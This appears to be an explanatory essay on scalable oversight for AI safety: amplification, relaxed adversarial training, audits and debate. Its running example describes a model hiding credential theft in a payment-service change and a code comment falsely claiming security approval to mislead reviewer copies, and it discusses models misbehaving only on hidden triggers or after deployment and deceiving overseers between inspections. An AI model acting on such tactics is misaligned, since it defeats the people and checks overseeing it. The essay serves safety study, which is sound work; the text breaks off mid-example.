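# AI-assisted humans as judges of unacceptable behaviour in stronger models

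## Building an overseer from a human and copies of the model

Training can leave an AI model with an unintended goal, an aim that differs from what its developers wanted and may show only on unusual inputs. Adversarial training is a way to deal with this. An adversary, which may be a person or another system, searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and developers train the model to behave otherwise on them. Every round needs an overseer to judge which outputs were unacceptable. The standard for acceptable behaviour should be high enough that a model that always meets it is safe, but low enough that meeting it costs little performance, so honest mistakes count as acceptable.

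A person can judge a short email by this standard, but their judgement is much less reliable for a change to forty functions in a payment system, written by a model that programs better than they do. Amplification is the proposal to let the person use the model itself as help. The person and many calls to a model M form a composite overseer, Amp(M), which ought to judge better than either the person or M alone.

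### The procedure

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the method under the name iterated amplification. One cycle runs like this:

1. A person receives a question and writes a sub-question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of M answers the sub-question. The person reads the answer and writes another sub-question, up to a fixed number.
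3. The person combines what came back into an answer to the original question. That answer is the output of Amp(M).
4. A separate model learns to predict the person's choices, both the sub-questions and the way of combining, and takes over the person's role for most questions.
5. M trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, until it gives in one step roughly what Amp(M) took many steps to reach.
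6. The new M goes back into step 2.

In the implementation, these steps run at the same time. At first M answers at random and is no help, so it can only learn the answers the person gives unaided. Once M has learned those simple answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and M learns these answers in turn. If the person asks five sub-questions each time and every cycle works perfectly, an answer after ten cycles corresponds to a tree with 5¹⁰ questions at its base, nearly ten million. M doesn't learn the tree itself, because its training data contain only the question and the final answer, and it may get from one to the other in a quite different way.

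The answer to "is this output acceptable?" can serve as a score to train a model against. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use such scores, but their experiments used plain imitation.

Those experiments covered five puzzles with exact answers. In one, a permutation shuffles 64 items and the question is where item x ends up after k shuffles. The question is split in half, so to find where x goes after 40 shuffles, one copy is asked where it goes after 20, and another is asked where *that* item goes after 20 more. The other puzzles were evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over wildcard patterns, finding distances in a directed graph, and finding which tree of a forest a vertex belongs to. M learned all five almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers, using about twice the computation per question. Its supervision consisted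 of between 6,000 and 24,000 requests for a decomposition per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of worked examples.

However, the experiments used a hand-written program instead of a person to split each puzzle correctly, and the most elementary questions ("where does σ send x?") received true answers automatically. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The experiments do support the claim that the training loop can be stable without any outside measure of success, provided that a good way to split the task is already known.

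### A code change taken apart

Suppose M has written a forty-function change to a payment service, and the overseer must decide whether the change hides something harmful. One pass through Amp(M) might go as follows.

| Sub-question | Who answers | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| What should the change do? | The person, from the original request | Add crash diagnostics |
| What does each function do? | Forty copies of M, one function each | Forty short descriptions |
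| Does any function, taken alone, leak, delete or disable something? | The same forty copies | No |
| Which functions send data out of the service? | One copy, from the forty descriptions | Only the crash uploader |
| What does the uploader send? | One copy, from the uploader's code | The diagnostics buffer |
| Is the change acceptable? | The person | Yes |

Suppose one function copies request headers, which carry login tokens, into the diagnostics buffer. A second switches the buffer on for every customer, and the uploader sends it to an outside address. Together the three functions steal credentials, yet every answer in the table is defensible. One copy leaves out the headers when it condenses its function to "records request details for debugging", and then nobody asks what the buffer contains.

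The overseer would have caught it by asking for a list of every place the login tokens can reach. That question can be split up function by function, but the person has to think of it or a copy of M has to suggest it. Without a lead, the overseer has to check combinations of functions, and forty functions make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

### Why the overseer should stay ahead

Amp(M) should outperform M. The person can always give the whole question to one copy of M and repeat its answer, so Amp(M) need never do worse than M, and it does better whenever splitting the question among copies helps. M is trained to imitate Amp(M) and lags behind it. In the permutation puzzle, M's accuracy stayed below Amp(M)'s throughout, at every question depth. A developer who trains M into a slightly stronger M′ can therefore use Amp(M) to judge M′, then build Amp(M′) to judge the next model, without an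 unaided human ever having to judge the strongest model.

This approach requires a question that can be broken into parts. Christiano and colleagues need the extra copies to provide only some improvement, since M can still learn from ten copies that do 10% better than one. They add that copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and that copies have no office politics. In their example, a person choosing between two transit designs has different copies estimate construction costs, forecast use, or look for groups of riders whom a design serves badly, and then weighs the results.

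An overseer that is slightly better than M on average is enough to improve M, but it may not be enough to judge M in adversarial training, where the adversary searches for outputs on which M fails. An overseer 10% better than M across ordinary questions could still fail every time to catch the credential theft described above.

The argument also assumes small steps. If training carries M′ past Amp(M), the judge is weaker than what it judges, and imitation makes this less likely than training on a reward does. It assumes a sound start, too: a careful person, and a first model whose answers are honest as far as they go. Soundness of the parts doesn't automatically carry over to the whole, since one group of copies may pick a sensible-looking subgoal and another may pursue it with no idea what it was for. (Being ahead at answering questions also leaves open whether everything M knows reaches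 the person.)

This kind of overseer also takes a lot of computation. In the puzzles, one amplified answer took between three and ten calls to M and as many to the model of the person. The review in the table takes over eighty answers from M if each copy answers its questions separately, and it goes only one level down. Adversarial training would need such a verdict on every suspicious output the adversary finds. Using a learned model of the person keeps the human hours manageable, but it makes the judge partly a prediction of what a person would have asked.

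### Whether questions come apart

Early tests used people in place of models because people were then the only capable general reasoners available. In late 2018, programmers worked on problems in relay, each spending ten minutes on code passed on by strangers. They solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

Ought (2020), a research organisation, came closer to the overseer's task. It took short structured arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. Participants who saw a claim with no argument judged it at chance. When participants judged the individual steps of arguments one or two levels deep, their judgements separated true claims from false ones better than chance across a range of settings, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible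 by itself. This is evidence that checks of single steps can be combined to judge a whole claim. But doing better than chance on film reviews is a low bar, and the method only catches a false claim if a step in its argument looks wrong by itself, which isn't always the case.

Very long decompositions have worked at least once with language models in place of people, though on a different kind of task. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a note on a personal website, describes the MAKER paper, in which a language model completed a million steps without an error by voting among independent samples. But the note also stresses that a deterministic procedure could verify the answer to every step. There is no such check when a copy of M condenses a function into one line, and the code review went wrong at that step.

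Factories and supply chains show that many problems can be split up well. Amplification requires more, because every sub-question too hard to judge directly must be split again, and a single one that can't be split can make the final answer wrong. The relay, film-review and million-step results don't show how often that happens when the question is whether a strong model's output is acceptable.

### Errors that add up, and errors that copies share

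Mistakes accumulate even when a question is split perfectly into sub-questions. If an answer depends on ten sub-answers and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one is wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their puzzles. Amp(M) was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than M was on questions one level shallower, because Amp(M) needed several correct answers at once.

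Reliability amplification is the attempt to push the error back down by redundancy. Ask three copies and take the majority. If each is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two fail or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So 10% becomes 2.8%, and five copies bring it to about 0.9%. Now keep each copy's error at 10% but let half of it come from a fault common to all of them. With probability 0.05 every copy fails together. Otherwise each fails independently with probability q = 0.05/0.95, about 0.053, and the majority is wrong with probability

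0.05 + 0.95 × (3q² − 2q³) ≈ 0.058

Three copies now leave 5.8%, five leave 5.1%, and a thousand would leave 5%.

A fault common to every run does more damage when the cycle repeats. In a rough model, each cycle splits a question ten ways, needs all ten answers right, then runs this process three times and takes the majority answer. The split raises a small error rate e to about 10e, and the vote turns that into roughly 3 × (10e)², or 300e². If e starts below one in 300, the error shrinks with each cycle, and 0.1% becomes 0.03%. If e starts above that, the error grows, and 1% becomes 2.6% after one cycle and 13% after two. But if half of the 0.1% comes from a common fault, the split multiplies that half by ten and the vote can't correct it. The error after one cycle is then about 0.5%, five times the starting rate. Even a very small common fault eventually dominates the error unless something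 other than more votes removes it.

*Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* argues that a weak checker is enough if it is more likely to flag a bad output than a good one and repeated checks fail independently enough. If a copy flags 30% of bad changes and 10% of good ones, a hundred independent checks would raise about thirty flags on a bad change and ten on a good one, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But copies of one model share weights and training data, so it is doubtful that their checks are independent enough. Using different models or different ways of splitting the question would help to the extent that their blind spots differ.

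An overseer can also reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. If an output passes only when all three copies approve it, and each copy makes independent errors 10% of the time in both directions, wrong acceptances (bad outputs that pass) fall to 0.1%, while wrong rejections (good outputs that fail) rise to 27%. That may be acceptable when the aim is to catch catastrophic behaviour. But if half the error on bad outputs is common to all three copies, wrong acceptances fall only to about 5%.

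Voting is harder when a question has many good answers. Three good descriptions of a function may share almost no wording, so no answer gets a majority. One remedy is to let the copies discuss the question, have each propose an answer, and choose at random among the proposals that most of them approve. This lowers the failure rate as long as sound copies recognise bad proposals more often than chance and no faulty copy is much cleverer than the rest. If the copies can't tell good answers from bad at all, and 1% of possible answers are bad, the failure rate stays at 1% however many copies take part.

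### Inputs that corrupt a copy

Copies of a model can share a fault because the same input causes it in each of them. Suppose the crash uploader contains a comment to reviewers that the security team has already approved it, and M tends to treat such comments as true. If ten copies read the comment, all ten will return the wrong verdict. Security amplification tries to make such inputs harder to construct by limiting what each copy sees.

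In the usual design, no copy reads the whole input. A copy might receive "a function with body [x] and comment [y]", where [x] and [y] are references that other copies can open. It can ask what [x] does to the network without reading [y]. A copy that opens a reference sees a small piece of the input and passes on an answer in its own words. A misleading argument usually takes some space to set up, and the hope is that no piece is large enough to hold one. An attacker would then need an input that leads the copies to rebuild the attack among themselves, which should be much harder.

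We can make "small" precise by imagining a person who invents questions at random and writing μ(Q) for the probability that they come up with Q. The complexity of Q is then −log₂ μ(Q) bits. We write k\* for the complexity of the simplest question that corrupts a single copy. The scheme works if every question above some floor breaks into strictly simpler ones and the floor lies below k\*, because then no copy is ever asked a question complex enough to corrupt it. Testers can check the floor to some extent. One person trying a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, gets through about 250,000 a year, so a team with some automation could plausibly cover 100 million, or 27 bits, but no team will cover 10³⁰.

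Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, quotes Christiano as willing to accept an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. A vocabulary of a thousand words gives a billion three-word strings, which suggests how little a single copy would see at once. The references would still let it deal with much larger things indirectly.

### What small pieces leave out

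Wei Dai objects that a good deal of human judgement doesn't work on pieces that small. He compares it to translation, where a fluent translator can't write down everything they know about French because much of it comes to mind only when they have a sentence in front of them. If the sentence is split into fragments and given to separate people, that knowledge is lost. He argues that the same holds for corrigibility, roughly, being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. A corrigible person builds a picture of the user from everything they know about people, reads the request in that light, and balances it against the user's values. People can introspect on hardly any of this. An overseer built from people who each see only a fragment would therefore take requests too literally and misread them without noticing.

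He also doesn't think it helps to learn the missing knowledge from outside experts, because large questions risk corrupting the expert and small ones don't draw out the knowledge.

In the discussion below the post, Christiano replied that only a narrower property has to be preserved when people handle small inputs. Wei Dai's test case is an assistant that, asked to make money, hacks into the user's bank without knowing that the user would object. Christiano counts this as a failure of competence. The assistant would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it expected the user to correct it otherwise. Such active evasion seems to him much easier to rule out than every misunderstanding. He wants a small core of reasoning that never works against correction, and he expects its grasp of people to improve with amplification, but he didn't claim to have found one. He called the objection reasonable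 but not decisive, agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities, and granted that a large organisation of aligned agents is not guaranteed to be aligned itself. Wei Dai conceded that he had misread what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and that he had no strong intuition either way on a narrower meaning. He also objected that people who handle only tiny inputs are acting as "human transistors", so one might as well write the algorithm down. Christiano answered that such an algorithm might be hopelessly slow until amplification made it competitive, and that people can still express more on small inputs than anyone could code by hand.

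I think it matters here which job the copies are doing.

The reply is strongest when M acts as an agent, because honest mistakes are acceptable there and an agent that misunderstands but then accepts correction does limited harm. The same excuse doesn't apply to an overseer, whose whole task is to understand what it is looking at. When it misreads an output, even in good faith, the result is a wrong acceptance. An experienced reviewer might have stopped at the payment service, because a request for crash diagnostics gave no reason to change a default for every customer. The reviewer would become suspicious by seeing the request and the change side by side.

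Larger pieces would let a copy of M use that sort of knowledge, but would also leave more room for an attack. Another participant in the discussion described much the same trade-off, in which well-informed copies are competent but open to corruption, and restricted copies are safe but not competent enough. The participant was unsure whether anything in between would be both safe enough and competent enough.

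## Judging descriptions of inputs: relaxed adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, the overseer has a concrete output to judge. But some of the inputs that would make a model misbehave don't exist until the model is in use, so no adversary can supply them. Relaxed adversarial training is a proposal to have the adversary describe such situations instead of producing them, and the overseer judge what the model would do.

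### Inputs that nobody can produce

Paul Christiano's standard example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge that is the product of two primes nobody has published. Suppose a model looks for those primes in everything it reads and behaves badly only when it finds them. Even an adversary who understood the model perfectly would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour in training. Someone will probably publish the factors eventually, though, and the deployed model will then read them.

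A developer can show a model a fake news story or bank balance, but can't fake the factors of a number, because the model can check them by multiplying them together.

Christiano calls the example silly, and a real model is unlikely to use this trigger, but the same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. A model trained on web text could take the date as a clue to whether it is still in training, and wait until 2030 to misbehave. A developer can type "2030" at the top of a prompt, but can't supply everything else a model would read that year. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be harder to deal with than the factors of RSA-2048, which we know exist, because an adversary couldn't show that such a proof is possible.

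One suggestion is to let the adversary make small changes to the model. If part of the model amounts to "misbehave when the factors appear", a small edit might turn it into "misbehave", while a model with no such part should need a larger edit to misbehave. But a good model may be able to predict what a hostile system would do. A small edit could turn that useful ability into harmful behaviour, and the test would then wrongly reject the model. A model could also carry its trigger in such a scrambled form that only a very large edit would set it off. Checking whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general, so the adversary can't count on being able to unscramble the trigger.

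### From an input to a description

Christiano's answer was to ask less of the adversary. It can offer a pseudo-input such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the overseer has to say how the model would behave on an input like that. If the overseer can find the part of the model that checks for the factors and see what it leads to, the factors themselves aren't needed. (How anyone could see that much of a model is a separate problem.)

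Christiano wanted pseudo-inputs to satisfy two requirements. It should still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on them, and it should be easy for the adversary to find a bad one if any exist. Meeting the second requirement makes the first harder to meet, because every extra description the adversary may use is one more on which the model can fail. At the extreme, the adversary could offer "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone". Even a harmless model would fail on that description if the overseer accepted it as true. He therefore allowed descriptions of the form "an input that contains X" and ruled out those that presuppose the failure.

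Descriptions should also help for a more general reason. Searching for a bad input is the counterpart of proving that none exists. The most basic proof would list every possible input and show that the model behaves acceptably on each, but there are 10³⁰⁰ possible inputs of just a hundred words from a thousand-word vocabulary. A judgement about a description covers a whole class of inputs at once, so the proof can be much shorter. However, the test is also stricter, because the model can fail on a description that no real input will match, such as one that mentions a proof that doesn't exist.

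### The penalty

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, turned the idea into a penalty that developers can add to training. In the first version, Amp(M) is both the adversary and the checker. Adv(M) is the pseudo-input Amp(M) gives when asked for one on which M is especially likely to do something unacceptable. C(M, α) is Amp(M)'s answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, when asked whether M is unacceptable on the pseudo-input α. The penalty is C(M, Adv(M)).

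This treats a situation that will come up every day and one that will almost certainly never come up as equally serious. It also leaves someone to draw up the rules about which descriptions count. Hubinger's second version uses probabilities instead:

penalty = P(α arises in deployment) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given that α arises)

Amp(M) supplies both estimates. Suppose the adversary describes a request that gives M write access to a payment service and mentions that nobody will review the change. Amp(M) estimates that 1% of inputs in deployment will fit this description, and that M would plant something harmful in 30% of those cases. The penalty is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. If training lowers the 30% to 2%, the penalty falls to 0.0002, and the adversary will do better with some other description.

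The product is the probability that the situation arises *and* M misbehaves in it, so it can't exceed M's total probability of misbehaving. It equals that total when the description covers every input on which M fails, but otherwise it can be lower. For example, if the product is 0.3% for the first description and 0.2% for a second situation that doesn't overlap with it, M misbehaves on at least 0.5% of inputs. The adversary can raise the product to 0.5% by describing both situations at once.

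The description "any input at all" covers them trivially. The first factor is then 1, the second is M's total probability of misbehaving, and the adversary contributes nothing. Hubinger gives two reasons to keep an adversary anyway. It can present its case in a form that is easier for the overseer to check, and developers can train it separately, rewarding it for describing inputs on which M is likely to fail.

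The second version also makes it less important to ban descriptions that already include the failure. If M is harmless, hardly any real input would lead it to try to kill everyone, so the first factor, and therefore M's penalty, is close to zero.

A conditional probability has no obvious meaning when the condition is a mathematical fact that is already either true or false. Hubinger proposes asking Amp(M) for the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if A and B both hold, with the price refunded if B turns out to be false. An answer of 30 cents means that the probability of A given B is 0.3.

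A penalty based on the share of inputs that fit a description would be tiny for a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048. Only a minute fraction of inputs will ever contain them, even if it is nearly certain that some input eventually will. Hubinger's alternative is to treat deployment as a fixed set of inputs and check whether *any* of them fits the description, which suits a trigger that needs to fire only once.

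A reader of *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* pointed out a circularity. The situations that arise in deployment depend partly on which model training produces, and training depends on which situations the adversary expects in deployment. If the adversary proposes a dangerous situation, training should remove the danger. That makes the situation less likely, so the adversary has less reason to propose it, and the training pressure that removed the danger disappears. Amp(M) could avoid this by making its estimates as if training stopped now and the current M were deployed.

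### Four conditions for the judge

Even if Amp(M) itself is acceptable, which is a separate problem, it may not be able to judge M well enough. Hubinger lists four conditions that have to hold. Here, ε is the largest chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment that the developers will tolerate.

1. When the overseer puts M's chance of unacceptable behaviour below ε, it really is below ε.
2. For any bad model, meaning one whose chance is above ε, there is a description that would convince the overseer of this.
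3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. There is a good model that is not too hard to find in training and that the overseer can be *confident* is below ε.

To make accurate estimates, the overseer needs to know what counts as unacceptable and have a fair idea of what deployment will be like. It also has to estimate M's behaviour on inputs containing the factors without having any such inputs to try out. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible for two reasons. First, a condition that M has no information about and can't test for shouldn't affect what M does, so the overseer can ignore it. Second, Amp(M) includes M, so it should have information about every condition that M does. However, better information about deployment could also help M choose when to misbehave.

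The overseer needn't be certain that a bad model is bad. It is enough that the overseer can't become confident that the model is good. Hubinger assumes an overseer that is suspicious of a model unless it understands the model well enough to know that it would have noticed a problem. With such an overseer, the adversary only needs to propose a moderately plausible way for the model to go wrong. If parts of the model are opaque, almost any failure that the visible parts don't rule out is plausible enough.

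One objection to the idea that finding the description is easy is that proposing is usually harder than checking. The adversary has to come up with a dangerous situation in advance, whereas the model only has to recognise it when it arrives. According to the reader who raised this objection, Hubinger's answer depends on whether M already represents the situation. A model that waits for a particular trigger has to represent that trigger somewhere, so an adversary with a good enough view of M can read it off. This doesn't cover a model that would turn against its developers only after more time to think or after learning something new about its circumstances, because neither M nor the adversary has come up with the situation yet.

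Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical and probably the hardest. The suspicion that helps an overseer reject bad models also makes it harder to accept good ones. Suppose the overseer initially sees a 10% chance of unacceptable behaviour and ε is 0.1%. The odds of unacceptable behaviour have to fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 999, so the evidence from inspecting the model must be about 111 times more likely if the model is acceptable than if it isn't. A record of good behaviour can't supply this if a bad model would have behaved equally well. A safe model can therefore fail if nobody can verify that it is acceptable. The model must also be competitive with models that nobody can verify.

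### What a clean record is worth

Descriptions would be unnecessary if misbehaviour were purely random. Suppose M behaves acceptably at each step with a fixed probability p, independently of the other steps, and that p is the same in training and deployment. We know nothing about p beforehand, so we treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. M then behaves acceptably on n consecutive training steps.

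The chance of such a record is pⁿ, so after seeing it our belief about p has density (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that M also gets through m deployment steps without a failure is the average of pᵐ under that belief:

∫₀¹ pᵐ (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(m + n + 1)

The chance of at least one failure in deployment is what remains, m/(m + n + 1). With a million acceptable steps in training:

| Deployment steps (m) | Chance of at least one failure |
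|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 91% |

So the record is reassuring only when deployment is much shorter than training. Getting the chance of misbehaviour in deployment down to 0.1% takes roughly a thousand training steps for every deployment step, and a widely used model goes through more steps in deployment than in training. Hubinger notes that it is pessimistic to assume all values of p are equally likely, since random misbehaviour may be rare to begin with.

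The figures improve a lot if the world can survive a few failures. If irreversible harm takes d separate failures, its chance is roughly the chance of one failure raised to the power d. A 10% chance of one failure becomes about 1% for two and 0.1% for three. Hubinger got this rule from numerical experiments and describes it as highly approximate. If the d failures must be consecutive, the chance is lower still.

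A model with an unintended goal might deliberately act at random because it can't tell training from deployment. Suppose it gains only if it gets through all of training without being caught and then misbehaves at least once in deployment. If it behaves acceptably on each step with probability p, over n training steps and m deployment steps, it succeeds with probability pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), which is largest when pᵐ = n/(m + n). Its chance of misbehaving at least once in deployment is then m/(m + n), almost exactly the same as that of the model whose failures were accidental. When training and deployment have the same number of steps, this chance is also 50%.

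All of this depends on the failure rate being the same in training and deployment. If M can tell the two apart, its failure rate can differ between them. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, or only from 2030, never misbehaves in training, however long the training lasts. Raising n from a million to a billion would give the developers a much better estimate of M's failure rate in training, but no information about its failure rate in deployment.

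Developers could try to restore the assumption by using M only on inputs that are likely in training by M's own estimate, or by training M to "forget" whatever it has learned about the difference between the two settings. The first option rules out many of the new situations where people would want to use a powerful model, and both require access to how M represents the two settings. Even if they worked, they would only make the calculation above apply again.

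### Whether anyone could know that the search was complete

Christiano made the case for adversarial training in a 2018 essay on worst-case performance, but acknowledged its main weakness, that the adversary will probably miss some failures however hard it searches. To illustrate, he supposed that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand years only about ten more. The real world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so it would keep exposing failures that the adversary had missed.

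Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, went further in a comment on the essay. He thought it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information would find every failure, but he doubted that anyone could know it had, in the sense of having a strong argument that no failures remained. He liked the research and expected it to remove some ways of failing, but saw no reason for optimism about a guarantee.

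Christiano didn't answer that point directly, but his replies to Shah's objections to two related methods are relevant to it. One method is verification, in which a proof shows that the model behaves acceptably on every input. Shah objected that verification techniques are usually designed for a standard of good behaviour that can be consulted any number of times with negligible resources, whereas here the standard is an overseer that takes substantial resources to run. Christiano replied that the overseer needs only somewhat more resources than the model, so verification should need only somewhat more as well. Shah still expected a guarantee to take orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and more again in a complicated environment. Christiano thought this depended on how easy it is to be acceptable. If every model has an acceptable one close to it, and the task itself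 uses nearly all of the model's capacity, the guarantee might require few additional resources. Shah agreed that his objection wasn't always true and so wasn't a clear obstruction.

The other method is to look inside the model. Christiano argued that a really harmful failure takes intelligence, and that training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A harmful plan would therefore leave traces on ordinary inputs. Shah read this as assuming that models don't generalise beyond their training data, but accepted Christiano's clarification that he wasn't assuming this. The RSA-2048 model fits the argument well, since it has to look for the factors in every input, even harmless ones.

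These answers make a guarantee seem less impractical, but neither they nor Hubinger's formulation supplies the strong argument that Shah wanted. Hubinger's formulation moves the doubt from the adversary to the overseer, which has to be right when it reports that the chance of failure is below ε. I don't think that solves the problem, but it helps to have it in one place, because an overseer can at least say that it doesn't know.

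### The scheme among eleven proposals

By 2020 relaxed adversarial training had become a component of other safety plans. Five of the eleven proposals in Hubinger (2020), *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, include it. Three combine it with amplification plus some form of reinforcement learning or approval, one with imitative amplification alone, and one with recursive reward modelling, in which assistants trained on easier tasks help people to evaluate harder ones.

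The simplest version uses imitative amplification. M learns to imitate Amp(M), as in the iterated scheme described earlier, while also learning to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to M. Hubinger compares this with a plan in which Amp(M) inspects M only occasionally, using adversarial attacks and tools for examining its internals, and developers intervene if Amp(M) finds a problem. Under that plan, M may start deceiving its overseer between inspections and hide the evidence from the next one. A penalty applied throughout training could steer M away from deception before it starts.

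Constant judging takes far more of the overseer's time, but it also puts M under pressure to pass. This should make it easier to find a model that passes, as the hardest of the four conditions requires. However, the same pressure could also produce a model that passes without being acceptable.

Hubinger would rather have the overseer enforce a simpler property that rules deception out, because he doesn't expect it to recognise deception directly in every case. His candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what Amp(M) would say, rather than by the output's effects. Such a model has no reason to behave well now so that it can do something else later. If overseers could check for myopia reliably, they wouldn't have to imagine every situation in which M might misbehave, and the scheme would largely stop needing pseudo-inputs. Hubinger later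 told a reader that he preferred this way of putting it.

The Alignment Research Center has kept the penalty but is trying to replace the judge with a mathematical estimate of how often a model will cause a catastrophe. It plans to build an estimator that stays accurate even when a model is under pressure to fool it, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would supply probabilities in place of Amp(M), though someone would still have to define what counts as a catastrophe.

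Work on this has started with very small questions. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares methods for estimating how often a language model will produce a particular token when that is extremely rare. One method, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the token and then corrects for the oversampling. It has to find such inputs, so it would fail in the RSA-2048 case. Another method extrapolates from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and doesn't need to find an example. Estimating the probability of a single token is still far from judging whether a model will betray its users.

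### Google DeepMind's plan of 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its lead author, Rohin Shah, had earlier doubted that anyone could know the search was complete. The plan divides training much as Christiano and Hubinger did. "Amplified oversight" aims to get good judgements of a system's behaviour, and "robust training" aims to work out where those judgements are needed, so that the system behaves as intended in situations that training didn't cover. A step between the two uses the judgements to improve the model.

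Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to AI systems surpassing human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as the capability gap between a model and its judge widens, especially at the speed and scale at which machines work. They therefore want AI systems to help humans oversee other AI systems. Unlike Amp(M), this is a general commitment rather than a fixed procedure. It doesn't require the assistant to be a copy of the model being judged, and it leaves open how much a person checks.

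Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned when it causes harm that it *knows* the developer didn't intend. They class harm that the system didn't foresee as a mistake, and leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering such as testing and staged release. Christiano and Hubinger similarly treated honest mistakes as acceptable.

The larger difference is that DeepMind's plan adds a second line of defence in case training fails. It treats the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting what it can access. Shah and colleagues also warn against using the monitor as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Hubinger's penalty uses its judge as a training signal throughout training, whereas DeepMind's plan would keep at least one judge out of training so that its verdicts would still be informative if training had gone wrong.

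Shah and colleagues assume continuity instead of setting a bound such as ε. They expect general capabilities to improve without large jumps as computing power and research effort increase, even if progress becomes very fast in calendar time. Developers could then test each part of the plan on one generation of models and discover its flaws before the next. This standard is more practical than a guarantee, but it works less well against a model that misbehaves only after a trigger, because every test will look fine until the trigger appears.

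### Audits with simulated situations

Automated alignment audits are the part of developers' everyday practice closest to the original scheme. One example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditor model acts it out with the target model over many turns, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the target calls. A judge model reads the transcripts and scores each on a list of behaviours, such as deception or going along with a user's delusions. Anthropic used early versions of Petri in the pre-release audits it reported in its 2025 system cards for Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

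The judge here is a language model with written scoring instructions. When Anthropic audits its own models, the judge may well belong to the same family as the target, as in amplification, but no person splits the question into parts for each judgement. People choose the situations, write the criteria and read the transcripts the judge marks as most worrying. They will probably never see a transcript the judge wrongly passes, so wrong acceptances are harder to discover than wrong rejections.

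In Hubinger's scheme, the overseer judges a pseudo-input directly, and nobody has to make the situation it describes happen. The researcher's few sentences in an audit are a little like a pseudo-input, but the auditor turns them into a concrete conversation before anyone judges anything. Judging is far easier with an actual response to look at, but the original limitation returns because the auditor has to construct the situation. It can invent a bank's reply or an empty office, but it can't produce the factors of RSA-2048, and a target that detects signs of staging may behave differently from how it would in deployment.

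The scores aren't Hubinger's penalty, either. If the auditor gets a model to misbehave in 30 of 100 conversations, that result estimates the second factor for one kind of situation. Someone would still have to estimate how often the situation comes up in real use. An audit just before release also comes after most of the training, so it is closer to the occasional inspections in Hubinger's comparison than to a penalty that shapes the model throughout.

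## Critics and debate, and arguments that no judge can check

Nobody reviewing the payment service thought to ask where the login tokens could go. Another way to help a judge is to have a model come up with such questions and reward it for finding flaws. A critic is a model that points out flaws in another model's output, and debate lets the other model reply.

### From one objection to many

When a judge works with a critic, a model produces an output, the critic either objects to something in it or agrees with it, and the judge reads both and gives a verdict. The critic helps because a flaw is often much easier to check than to find. A judge who would need days to read forty functions can confirm in a few minutes a critic's claim that function 17 copies request headers into a buffer.

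Critics and debate are usually compared with consultancy, in which a model argues for its own output and nobody argues against it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that adding a critic helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

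Objections can be wrong too. For example, the headers may be harmless because an earlier step removed the tokens, and the judge may not know that. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that an objection can have flaws, as can the reply to it, and so on. They proposed having two models answer each other until they reach a point the judge can settle.

In the basic game, both models see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks as the winner the model that gave the most true, useful information. The models may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to lie. A debater loses if the opponent refutes even one of its statements. This keeps debates short, because the models only have to pursue the point they disagree on most. Irving and colleagues compare debate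 to Go, where an amateur can't judge a professional's move but can count the score at the end of the game.

The debate proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep the story consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up, and a single contradiction is enough to refute it. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. The claim also depends on the debaters being about equally strong, since a much stronger liar might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using two copies of the same model avoids this problem.

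### One dispute, step by step

Papers on debate usually call the two models Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice wrote the change to the payment service and claims it is acceptable. Bob objects that it sends customers' login tokens to an outside address. Alice replies that the crash uploader sends only the diagnostics buffer, which holds ordinary debugging details. Bob answers that function 17 copies the request headers into that buffer, and the headers contain the tokens.

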